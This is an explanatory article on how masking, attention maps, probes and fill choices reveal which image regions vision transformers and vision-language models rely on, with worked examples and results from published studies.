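# How masking and attention maps locate the image regions a transformer relies on

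## What it means for a transformer to rely on part of an image

A transformer is a neural network that turns its input into a list of vectors and repeatedly mixes information between them. The design comes from machine translation and is now used in systems that classify photographs or answer questions about them. These systems' answers don't show which part of the picture they depended on. A researcher can test this by hiding part of the picture, running the same model again and measuring how much the output changes. A transformer also computes attention weights as it runs, which a researcher can display as a map over the image. The map takes almost no extra computation and can suggest which regions to hide first, but a high weight on a region does not prove that the region affected the output.

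It matters which part of an image a model relies on because a model can be right for the wrong reason. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers that both did well on a standard photograph collection, including its horse pictures. One of them, an older design that predates transformers, recognized horses mainly by a source tag, a bit of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Its accuracy did not reveal this. Cutting the tag out markedly weakened this classifier's evidence for "horse" but barely changed the other's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the first classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

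Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was following the questioner's facial expressions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face. Testing him this way was a form of masking, because it removed the input he relied on.

### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard vision transformer. The model cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of P × P pixels. A 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches yields 196 patches, in a 14 × 14 grid. The model flattens the colour values of each patch into a list (16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers) and multiplies it by a learned matrix to produce a vector, the patch's token. To each token it adds a position embedding, a learned vector that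 marks where in the image the patch came from. It also puts a class token, which doesn't represent any patch, at the start of the sequence. The classifier at the end takes the final state of this token as its input.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. A small network processes every token separately, and an attention step moves information between tokens. Attention is therefore the only place where one patch can affect what happens to another. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined it as

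Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The model uses learned projections to compute a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The matrices Q, K and V hold these vectors for all tokens, one per row. To update a token, the model takes the dot product of its query with every token's key, which gives one number per token, larger where the query and key match. It divides these numbers by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in each key, because large dot products make training harder. The softmax then turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

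An attention weight is the share of the weighting that one token's value gets in the average another token receives. If the class token gives a patch a weight of 0.3, the patch's value gets 30% of the weighting in the class token's average. Each weight belongs to one attention head in one layer. A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own projections, and combines their outputs. The base-size vision transformer has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 sets of weights for each image.

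Because the layers mix information between patches, a token's position in the grid reliably shows which pixels it represents only before the first layer. After that layer, the token that began as the top-left patch already contains information from other patches, and after twelve layers it may contain a lot about the middle of the image.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text. It feeds the vision transformer's output to a language model. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) connected the two with a single learned matrix. Their model, LLaVA, multiplies the image features by this matrix to make them the same length as word vectors, then places them in the input sequence. In Qwen 2.5 VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors also enter the language model's context like any other token embedding. The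 language model then writes its answer one token at a time, attending to both image and text.

Many newer models compress the image so that one image token stands for several patches. Qwen3-VL merges each 2 × 2 block of features into a single token, and *VTCBench* (2025) reports that this gives 784 tokens for an 896 × 896 image, or one for every 32 × 32 pixels. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3 divides an image of the same size into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens, so each token covers 56 × 56 pixels. The squares used in an experiment on image tokens therefore cover about three times as much area in Gemma 3 as in Qwen3-VL.

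According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL also adds features from three intermediate levels of the vision encoder to the first three layers of the language model. Deleting an image token only at the language model's input would leave these added features in place, so the pixels have to be hidden to remove their information from both.

### The score and the score drop

Measuring an effect requires a number to watch. Call it the internal score, s: any single number read from the model, such as the logit of a class (its raw output before conversion to a probability) or the margin between two answers. Let x be the image and R a region of it, meaning any set of patches or pixels that one hides or keeps as a unit. Hiding R means replacing its contents with a fill, such as grey or blur, and the choice of fill can itself affect the result. The score drop is

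s(x) − s(x with R hidden)

Suppose the logit for "dog" is 9.0 on a full photograph, 5.5 with the dog's face covered and 9.4 with a nearby cat covered. The drop is 3.5 for the face and −0.4 for the cat, where the negative sign means that hiding the cat raised the score. *Grad-CAM* (2016) interprets its own occlusion maps this way. Regions whose removal lowers a class score count as evidence for the class, and regions whose removal raises it may contain something the model associates with another class.

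For a VLM, the score is often the log-probability of an answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the image, the question and the tokens before it. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) measures how much this score falls when an object's information is removed. A fall of 0.69 means that the correct answer has become half as probable. The experimenters remove the information inside the model by overwriting the hidden states of the object's tokens at a chosen layer with the average state of all the image tokens.

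The method is older than vision transformers. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether an image classifier located the object or just used its surroundings. Their classifier was a convolutional network, which passes small filters across the image. They slid a grey square over test photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class and the top-ranked label at each position. On a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still in view, the top label became "tennis ball". The procedure only involves altering the input and reading the output, so it works unchanged on transformers.

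### Observing a model and intervening on it

Zeiler and Fergus also found that the part of an image that most strongly activates a network's features can differ from the part its output depends on most, which is important for attention maps. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to the text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

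Reading an attention weight is the same sort of observation as reading that feature. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a head that, on a chest X-ray, put 34.6% of its attention on a single corner patch containing an annotation and almost none on the lungs. That is alarming and a good reason to investigate, but the figure describes only one of 144 heads and doesn't show whether removing the annotation would change the model's output.

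*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example of how observation and intervention can lead to different conclusions. A model takes two inputs and returns the first, and in the data the two inputs are always equal. Someone who observes only the second input can therefore predict the output perfectly. But changing the second input while holding the first fixed doesn't change the output, which correctly shows that the model doesn't use the second input.

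*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) distinguishes "direct image access", which is attention from text positions to image tokens, from "image dependence", which is the change in accuracy when the experimenter blocks that attention. Researchers still dispute how much attention can explain by itself. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) takes the view that attention maps alone give no causal explanation. Interventions are limited too. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that blocking a path measures how much the model degrades without it, but does not establish that the model uses that path in normal operation.

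An intervention examines a counterfactual, which here means the same model, with the same weights and the same question, run on an altered input. It does not mean how the scene would have looked if the dog had never been there. Almost any alteration can disturb a model a little, so some researchers subtract the effect of a harmless, or placebo, edit. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) defines reliance on a cue as the error rate after an edit that makes the cue misleading, minus the error rate after a matched edit that does not mislead. On two models, placebo edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

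### Necessary and sufficient regions

A region of an image is sufficient if the model's score stays high when everything else is hidden, and necessary if hiding it from the full image lowers the score. Suppose a VLM is asked whether there is a mug in a picture of a table with two mugs, and the score is the log-probability of "yes". The left mug is sufficient because the score should stay high when only that mug is visible. But it isn't necessary, since hiding it alone hardly changes the score while the right mug is still there. The two mugs together are necessary because hiding both lowers the score.

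If the question changes to whether there is a mug next to a plate, the plate becomes necessary. It is not sufficient, because a plate alone does not justify answering "yes". Whether a region is necessary or sufficient therefore depends on the score as well as the picture, and a small score drop does not show that a region is useless to the model.

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, formally define sufficient and necessary sets of pixels for image classifiers, where each pixel is either on or off. A sufficient set is a smallest set that restores the original label when all other pixels are off. A necessary set is a smallest set that changes the label when turned off while all other pixels stay on. Both definitions depend only on the top label, so a sufficient set can fail a stricter test that also requires the confidence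 score to stay high. For one photograph of a washbasin, the classifier's confidence was 0.6 on the whole image, but a tiny set of pixels was enough to recover the label "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.04.

They also found that a region may not be sufficient for a label even when it contains a smaller region that is. A small part of a ladybug photograph was enough for the label "ladybug", as was the whole photograph. But when they added a few more of the original pixels to the small part, the label became "eft", a young newt.

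### The model, the human eye and the world

A score drop shows what the model relies on, which need not match what a person would mark as relevant. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, tested how well the two match in CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text. They corrupted the image with noise, restored one token at one layer to its clean state, and measured how much of the lost score came back, which is the reverse of hiding a region and measuring the drop. They then compared each token's effect with how much its patch overlapped the box around the object named in the text. The correlation was 0.062 over 100 samples, and it stayed below 0.1 in larger vision-language models.

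These figures probably overstate the mismatch. The overlap measure divides the shared area by the combined area, so a patch entirely inside a box twenty times its size scores only 0.05. The token the paper highlights, which has a strong effect and an overlap of 0.049, could be such a patch. Tokens past the first layer also carry information from elsewhere in the image. Still, several other highly ranked tokens did not overlap the box at all.

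A fairer comparison gives people and models the same test. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) covered about a third of each of 200 images, in three positions, and collected descriptions from models and 60 online workers. This made it possible to compare which hidden areas changed the models' descriptions and which changed the workers', without asking anyone which areas seemed important.

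Janzing and colleagues stress that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal order among the things those inputs depict. A score drop after masking therefore doesn't show what causes what outside the computer. In chest X-rays, the two causal orders can be opposite. Doctors often insert a tube to treat a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and chest wall, but a model can use the tube to predict the pneumothorax. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight transformer-based models on the smallest pneumothoraces, training only a simple classifier on top of each. About 77% of these images showed a chest tube, compared with 11% of the images without the condition. The best model caught 96.7% of cases when a tube was visible, but no model did better than random guessing when there was no tube.

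Li and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to detect the tube. Their evidence compares different patients, who may also differ in other ways. Hiding the tube in the same image would test the conclusion directly. If they are right, the score would drop sharply. That drop would correctly identify the tube as the region the model relies on, even though the patient has the tube because of the pneumothorax.

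## Choosing the score to watch

Hiding the same region can produce a large score drop or almost none, depending on which number the experimenter reads. Take a VLM that has to answer "yes" or "no" to a question about a picture. It computes a logit for each answer, and the margin m is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". If these are the only possible answers, the probability of "yes" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

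This curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends, where researchers say it saturates. If hiding a region lowers the margin from 6.9 to 3.9, the probability falls only from 0.999 to 0.980. An equal drop in margin, from 1 to −2, lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.12 and changes the answer. The table also includes a case in which the model already prefers "no".

| Margin before and after hiding | Drop in margin | Drop in probability | Drop in log-probability |
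|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 → 3.9 | 3 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 1 → −2 | 3 | 0.61 | 1.81 |
| −3 → −6 | 3 | 0.045 | 2.95 |

The log-probability saturates only near certainty, but an experimenter who picks images that the model answers confidently is starting in exactly that range.

### Probabilities, logits and margins

Saturation also conceals regions that count against the answer. If the probability is already 0.999, hiding such a region can raise it by at most 0.001. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found the same limit near zero. They gave the small language model GPT-2 sentences in which John and Mary go somewhere and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had found two attention heads that make the right name less likely. Zhang and Nanda altered the names in the sentence, then restored the original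 output of one head at a time. The alteration had already cut the probability of the right name to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03, and the probability score missed one of the two heads. When a stronger alteration cut the probability to 0.0005, the score missed both heads, but the difference between two logits still revealed them.

A single logit doesn't saturate, but it has no fixed zero point. Adding 2 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If hiding a patch of sky lowers the logits of "dog", "wolf" and "car" by 2 each, the "dog" logit has dropped even though its margins over "wolf" and "car" are the same.

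The margin subtracts a rival answer's logit, which removes such shared changes, but the choice of rival affects which regions matter. The ears may distinguish "dog" from "wolf" but do little to distinguish "dog" from "car". If the experimenter always subtracts the highest competing logit, the rival can change from one masked image to the next, so it is clearer to name the rival in advance.

A margin can also fall because the altered image has disrupted the model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that general damage pushes the output towards even odds, which moves the margin even if the experimenter has changed nothing specific to the answer. In a masking experiment that starts at a margin of 6.9, this would look like a large score drop. They advise checking the log-probability of each answer separately. A margin well below zero is harder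 to explain by damage alone, though a model may tend to answer "no" when an image is unclear.

When there are many possible answers, the score can compare the chosen answer with all the others together, which avoids having to pick one rival. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) does this for image classifiers. It takes the log odds of a class, log(p / (1 − p)), on the full image and subtracts the log odds with a patch hidden. With only two answers, this difference is the drop in margin in different units.

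A negative score drop, like the cat's −0.4 in the earlier example, means that the region was lowering the answer's score. *DocAttriBench* (2025), which hides parts of scanned documents, groups negative scores with those near zero as signs of little or no contribution. This works for finding the region that best supports an answer, but it misses regions that mislead the model. A negative drop can also come from the fill, if the grey or blurred area resembles something that favours the answer.

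Probability is still useful for comparing models because, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out, their logits differ in scale. It is also closer to what a user would notice, since a fall from 0.999 to 0.980 will rarely alter the reply. Checking whether the top answer changes is closer still, but this measure records nothing until a region tips the answer, and then it attributes the whole change to that region. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several scores, which takes very little compute compared with running the model, and they trust the margin most when the scores disagree. That seems right for locating regions, with a change of answer as a separate check on whether the effect matters in practice.

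### Keeping the original answer fixed

A VLM's answer is often a sentence. Suppose the model generates "A dog is catching a red frisbee", but generates "The dog leaps across the grass" when the frisbee is hidden. Some of the difference may be rewording. The usual solution, called teacher forcing, is to feed the original sentence back to the model with the region hidden and measure how probable each word remains.

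Scoring the model's original answer keeps the experiment on the sentence that needs explaining. It also avoids the randomness of sampling a new answer and takes only one run per region. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives these last two reasons for scoring X-ray answers this way.

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, write the effect of region R on the token yₜ as

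Δ(t) = log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) − log p(yₜ | x with R hidden, y₍<t₎)

where y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before yₜ in the original answer. Adding Δ(t) over a phrase gives the drop in log-probability of the whole phrase, so the same run can produce a score for "red", for "frisbee" or for the full sentence.

*DocAttriBench* uses perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Its score is the log perplexity with the region hidden minus the log perplexity on the full page, which equals the total drop in log-probability divided by the number of tokens. In a long answer, this division can make a large effect on one word look small. If hiding a region lowers the log-probability of one word in a 20-token answer by 3 and doesn't change the rest, the sum is 3 but the average is 0.15. The average is fairer for comparing answers of different lengths, but the score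 for the single word best shows the region's effect.

A drawback of fixing the answer is that earlier words can make later ones easy to predict. Once the model has the words "a red double-decker", it can predict "bus" with little help from the image. Hiding the bus may then lower the score for "red" a lot but the score for "bus" very little. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) therefore tries to separate words that depend on the image from words that the language model would have supplied anyway. It cautions against comparing only the full image with no image, since a word's probability can rise and then fall as parts of the image are restored.

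### Comparing reasoning with and without a region

Regenerating the answer is the right choice for learning what the model would have written instead. In *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning*, Chaturvedi, Nair and colleagues (2025) do this for step-by-step reasoning with a procedure they call Contrastive Region Masking. They took 1,611 items from VisArgs, a collection of images with boxes around the regions relevant to each question. Each model wrote out its reasoning and a short answer for the original image, then again with the boxed region covered. The researchers used a separate language model to measure how similar the two versions were in meaning. A step counted as disrupted if its similarity fell below 0.80, and an answer counted as flipped if its similarity fell below 0.90.

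In one example, a boy on a sofa in a forest looks at a panda using a laptop. When the panda was covered in black, the model described a large black rectangle, took it for a television and concluded that the boy was watching TV. A fixed-answer score would have shown that "panda" became less probable, but not that the model had mistaken the black fill for a television.

Chaturvedi and colleagues also covered randomly chosen regions away from the box. The results for the two kinds of mask, as percentages of images, were:

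| Model | Any step disrupted: relevant box | Any step disrupted: random region | Answer flipped: relevant box | Answer flipped: random region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.1 | 79.0 | 58.8 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o | 92.9 | 92.8 | 74.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.6 | 95.6 | 85.7 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 93.7 | 93.7 | 75.7 | 55.4 |

The disruption rate is almost identical for relevant and random regions, so it doesn't show which region the reasoning relied on. The scoring rule probably explains much of this, because an image counts as disrupted if even one step changes, and the models sampled their reasoning with some randomness. If rewording alone had a 20% chance of pushing any one step below the threshold, a twelve-step chain would count as disrupted 93% of the time. Running the model twice on the untouched image would measure this background rate.

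Answer flips do depend on the region covered. Covering the relevant box flipped Gemini's answers 32 percentage points more often than covering a random region, but only 10 points more often for Qwen, whose answers changed most of the time whatever the experimenters covered. Keeping the original step and adding up its Δ(t) values, as Kang and colleagues do, would be a safer way to find the region behind a particular reasoning step.

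### Scores from the middle of the model

To find the depth at which a region starts to affect the answer, an experimenter needs a score for each layer, which the logit lens provides. A language model ends with a matrix, W, that turns its last hidden state into logits. The logit lens applies W to the hidden state h at an earlier layer, and the experimenter computes the margin from the resulting logits, Wh. Comparing the margins with and without the region at each layer shows where they start to differ.

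However, earlier layers may not store information in a form that W can decode. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lens often gives gibberish in early layers, and describes a remedy, the tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer. The layer at which the lens becomes useful also varies by object. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applied the lens to the image tokens of a VLM. Tokens on a plate yielded "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward, whereas tokens on a hat and a bowl yielded the object's name in the earliest layers. A score from one early layer would therefore detect the hat but not the plate. *PatchLens* (2026) also points out that later layers can overwrite the word that ranks first at layer 10.

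A linear probe can detect properties that don't correspond to any word in the model's answer. The experimenter trains this small classifier on hidden states from labelled examples, such as images with and without a pedestrian. It learns a list of weights w and a constant b, and its score for a new hidden state h is w·h + b. The experimenter can use this score to find which image region makes the model represent a pedestrian.

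The masking experiment shows that a region changes the probe's score, but not whether that change affects the model's behaviour.

### When the probe moves and the behaviour does not

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, examined this gap in a vision transformer trained to count up to ten black shapes. They trained probes to read the count from single tokens. They also copied a token's state from an image with two shapes into the model's run on an image with one, to see if the answer changed from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes read the count from the shapes' tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same tokens, yet copying one could change the answer.

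The classifier reads only the class token, so information in a patch token after the last attention step can't affect the output, even if a probe could read it with perfect accuracy. High accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which layer to probe. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that in the model Chameleon-7B, a probe on the full hidden state was accurate at every depth, although interventions had their largest effect at one early layer.

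In the first test, the experimenter records the output margin and the probe score in the same masked runs and compares them. If masking a region greatly lowers the probe score but doesn't change the margin, it has changed something inside the model, but there is no evidence that the answer relies on that region. Using the output probability instead of the margin could hide an effect, because the probability can saturate.

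A fall in both scores isn't quite enough, because hiding the region may lower each for separate reasons. The second test therefore leaves the image alone and alters the information that the probe reads. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the property from the hidden states and measures how much worse the model does at its task. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) adds two checks: removing the property should hurt performance more than removing an equal amount of random information, and putting the property back should restore most of the performance.

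For a single region, one can restore just the probe's reading. Let h be the hidden state on the full image and h_R the state with region R hidden. The experimenter replaces h_R with

h_R + [(w·h − w·h_R) / (w·w)] w

Restoring the masked state's original component along the probe direction w returns the probe score to its original value and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. If the output margin recovers, the information along w accounts for at least part of the region's effect. If it doesn't, the model may not use that information, or other tokens may still carry the effects of the mask.

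The model may also use the same property in a form that the probe missed. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) asked a VLM about photographs edited to remove an essential part of an object. Adding the probe's direction to a layer did not change the answers the model gave after reasoning, but adding a direction computed from class averages at the same layer raised balanced accuracy from 62.6% to 71.7%. Probes can also mislead about individual neurons. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026), disabling the ten neurons a probe had selected changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in two of the three VLMs studied.

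### Agreement between two signals

For models that produce movements instead of words, there may be no correct answer whose probability one could track. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) uses a score that measures whether two sources agree about where a robot is. The models in the paper take camera images and an instruction and output a robot's movements. An attacker can make the model act as if there were a second robot arm by placing a printed pattern in the camera's view.

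The robot's joint sensors, together with the known position of the camera, show which image tokens should contain the arm. The model's visual features give a second estimate. Wang and colleagues compare each token with typical robot and background features and convert the results into weights πₖ that sum to one. If dₖ is the distance from token k to the nearest token where the sensors place the arm, the inconsistency score is

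D = √(Σₖ πₖ dₖ²)

If all the weight lies on the real arm, D is zero. If a tenth of it lies on a pattern ten tokens away, D is √(0.1 × 100), or about 3.2.

When D exceeds a threshold, the defence ranks the tokens outside the arm by how strongly small changes to their pixels affect D. It hides the top token by setting all attention to it to zero throughout the vision encoder, then recomputes D. It continues down the list until D falls below the threshold or the defence reaches a fixed limit. A high score is bad here, so a positive score drop means the hidden tokens were causing the disagreement.

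A lower D doesn't by itself show that the robot will work, so its success rate must also be measured. In simulation, the OpenVLA model completed 0–10% of its tasks under eight kinds of attack, depending on the attack and the set of tasks. With the defence it completed 40–75%, compared with 53–78% without an attack. A real arm told to put a toy duck in a bowl succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts under attack and 16 of 20 with the defence. These figures compare the whole defence with no defence, so they don't show how much hiding the same number of random tokens would have helped.

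The score is reliable only if the sensors and the camera's recorded position are accurate. After a simulated five-degree rotation of the camera, the rotated view had a higher D than a normal view in about 95% of comparisons. A camera knocked out of position could therefore lead the defence to hide harmless parts of the scene. The score can also miss an attack that changes how the model represents the duck but not the arm, because the two estimates of the arm's position would still agree.

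## Hiding a region and what to put in its place

An image model takes a full grid of pixels as input, and no pixel value means "nothing here". A model may associate black, for example, with a screen or a night sky. To hide a region, an experimenter has to paint over it or intervene inside the model, by deleting the region's tokens or stopping other tokens from attending to them. These methods differ in how much of the region's information they remove, and all of them can add something the experimenter didn't intend.

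### Filling in the pixels

Changing the pixels is the most thorough way to hide a region, because the hidden content never enters the model. It also works on models whose internals are inaccessible. However, the model can still use clues outside the region, such as a shadow or the rest of the scene, and the outline of the mask can reveal what it covers. For example, a black patch cut exactly around a giraffe hides its coat but keeps its shape. A rectangular box hides the shape too, but it also covers some of the background.

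Filling the region with grey, black or the dataset's mean colour removes its texture and leaves a flat area with sharp edges. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps colours and rough shapes, so a blurred banana is still a yellow curve. Random noise removes the shapes but adds a strong texture.

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how much the fill matters for models that control simulated robots. They replaced parts of the camera image with an estimate of the background colour, black, or a mosaic of coarse blocks, and recorded how often the robot completed its task. The table gives the average fall in success rate, in percentage points, for OpenVLA and another robot model, π0.5.

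| Model and hidden region | Background colour | Black | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, target object | 76.45 | 45.85 | 29.15 |
| π0.5, gripper | 52.90 | 6.70 | 12.45 |
| π0.5, robot without gripper | 6.95 | 4.85 | 2.50 |
| OpenVLA, target object | 47.75 | 16.33 | 13.92 |
| OpenVLA, gripper | 52.33 | 8.67 | 34.50 |
| OpenVLA, whole robot | 69.42 | 66.00 | 66.92 |

Filling an object with the background colour hides its appearance and weakens its boundary. A black fill can leave a silhouette that a robot can still reach for, and a mosaic preserves the object's position and rough geometry. A robot can't reach for an object that blends into the table, so the extra 30.6 points that π0.5 lost when the target took on the background colour probably reflect the loss of the object's position.

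The fill can also change how much a model seems to rely on one region over another. Hiding the gripper from π0.5 does over seven times as much damage as hiding the rest of the robot when the fill is the background colour, but the two do almost equal damage when it is black. It is much more certain that OpenVLA relies on seeing the whole robot, because hiding it lowers success by 66 to 69 points with every fill. When only the gripper is hidden from OpenVLA, the mosaic does four times as much damage as black even though it preserves more of the original image, possibly because the coarse blocks are themselves disruptive.

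### When the score reacts to the mask

Most models learn from complete images. A photograph with a large grey square in it is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, so the model may handle it badly whatever the square covers. Let x_R be the image with region R hidden, and let s₀ be the score the model would give if R's content were gone and nothing had replaced it. The score drop then has two parts:

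s(x) − s(x_R) = [s(x) − s₀] + [s₀ − s(x_R)]

The first bracket is the effect of losing the content, which the experimenter wants to know. The second is the effect of the fill. They can't be measured separately because no image has a true hole in it, so s₀ is unknown.

Missingness bias is a systematic shift in a model's predictions towards certain classes, caused by masking. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example from a vision transformer that classifies brain scans. The model correctly classified a full scan as "tumor", but switched to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible. The shift towards "healthy" persisted across scans even when the masks avoided the central patches, where tumours were most likely.

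Suppose that any black square of a certain size lowers the margin for "tumor" by 2, and that losing the tumour itself lowers it by a further 3. Covering the tumour then lowers the margin by 5, and covering an irrelevant corner lowers it by 2. The corner looks like evidence for a tumour, even though the black square alone caused the drop.

According to Sridhar and colleagues, Jain and colleagues introduced a measure of this bias in 2022. It compares how often the model predicts each class on full images and on randomly masked ones. If p(c) is the share of full images that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) is the share of masked images, the bias is

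B = Σ_c q(c) ln(q(c) / p(c))

If the model labels half of the full scans "tumor" but only a tenth of the masked ones, B is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37. If the shares don't change, B is zero. The measure is imperfect, since random masks sometimes cover the tumor, and a model that then answers "healthy" is responding to missing evidence. B can also be zero when masking changes many individual answers, if equal numbers change in each direction.

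Jain and colleagues also found that importance maps from strongly biased models failed standard checks, such as removing the top-ranked features. One remedy is to retrain the model on masked images, but the resulting map applies to the retrained model, which may rely on different regions from the original. Jain and colleagues instead altered a transformer to ignore hidden patches.

Sridhar and colleagues later found that a much smaller correction often works as well or better. They leave the model unchanged and transform its logits z into Wz + b, choosing the matrix W and vector b so that the corrected prediction on a masked image matches the model's original prediction on the full image. For two classes, W and b contain only six numbers to learn. The correction works better with separate values of W and b for each fraction of the image hidden, because the bias grows with that fraction. In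 the same tests, replacing black with the mean colour gave inconsistent results.

This suggests that much of the bias is a common shift in the model's outputs. If so, it matters less when ranking regions of equal size. In the example above, the drops of 5 and 2 are both too high by 2, but the difference between them is still correct. It still matters when comparing a large region with a small one, or when deciding whether a single drop is really above zero.

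The correction is trained on random masks with the original prediction always as the target, even when a mask covers the tumour. It may therefore shrink some real effects along with the false ones.

### Generated backgrounds

An image-generating model can fill the region with plausible background, an approach that Sridhar and colleagues trace to Chang and colleagues (2018), among others. The main argument for it is that the result looks like an ordinary photograph, with no flat black shape for a VLM to mistake for a television, as happened with the hidden panda in *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning*.

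The main argument against generated fill is that the generator adds content of its own. It works from the surroundings, so it may paint back what the experimenter wanted to remove. Even a clean removal leaves a scene that suggests the object. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) erased objects from photographs and filled the gaps with generated background. Three VLMs still named the missing object in 27–45% of cases when asked to list everything in the picture, and wrongly answered yes in 56–70% of cases when asked directly whether it was there.

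A score drop measured this way can therefore be small even if the model uses the object's pixels, because it can also infer the object from the scene. To build a cleaner test set, Schaumlöffel and colleagues kept only the 2,248 of 6,403 objects that all three models found in the original image and missed in the edited version. Results from that set apply to objects the models couldn't infer from the surroundings, and may not hold for more predictable ones, such as a fork beside a plate.

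A plain box may produce a larger drop than a generated fill without being the better choice, because the box itself may cause some of the drop. In *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning*, covering a random region changed Qwen's answers almost as often as covering the relevant one. A generated fill with a smaller total effect could be more informative if it rarely changed the answer when applied to an irrelevant region.

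### Deleting tokens

A transformer can process sequences of different lengths, so an experimenter can delete a patch's token instead of choosing a fill. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, Transformer Input Sampling, that uses this property to avoid the artefacts of replacement. The remaining tokens keep their position embeddings, so the model still has information about where they were in the image.

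The shorter sequence may itself be unfamiliar to a model trained only on sequences of 196 patches. Built-in support for missing inputs doesn't guarantee an unbiased result either. Sridhar and colleagues found that it could worsen missingness bias in XGBoost, a decision-tree model for tables of data.

It also matters when the deletion happens. Deleting a token before the first layer removes the patch's content completely. In a VLM, however, experimenters often intervene between the image encoder and the language model, after many layers of attention have mixed the patches. Suppose an attention step gives a patch of grass the new value

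0.8 × (grass) + 0.2 × (dog)

Deleting the dog's token after this step leaves the grass token unchanged, including the 20% that came from the dog, so the language model can still use that information.

At this point in LLaVA-1.5, Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the tokens on an object with an average image token computed from a large collection of photographs. They then also replaced the tokens around the object. They measured how often the 7-billion-parameter model named the object and how accurately it drew a box around it.

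| Tokens replaced | Share of image tokens | Named correctly (%) | Located correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 58.10 | 35.34 |
| Object | 8% | 19.44 | 5.92 |
| Object and one ring around it | 14% | 11.25 | 0.73 |
| Object and two rings | 21% | 10.59 | 0.34 |
| Random tokens | 16% | 56.39 | 33.71 |

The object tokens already included every token that overlapped the object by at least one pixel, so the first ring should contain none of the object. Replacing it still cut correct naming from about 19% to 11%. Raising the share of random tokens from 8% to 16% hardly changed the result, so the ring must have held more useful information than an average part of the image.

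Traces of the object are a likely explanation, but the ring could also have helped by showing the object's immediate surroundings. Hiding the object's pixels before the encoder and then replacing the ring would separate these explanations. The ring could no longer hold traces of the object, so any remaining effect would have to come from the surroundings or the fill.

Information can also survive in a second copy of the image. InternVL-3.5 receives a small version of the whole picture along with detailed tiles cut from it. Replacing the object's tokens lowered the rate of correct naming by 9.5 percentage points when done only in the small version, by 6.6 when done only in the tiles, and by 50.1 when done in both. An experimenter who masked only one copy would have badly underestimated the object's importance.

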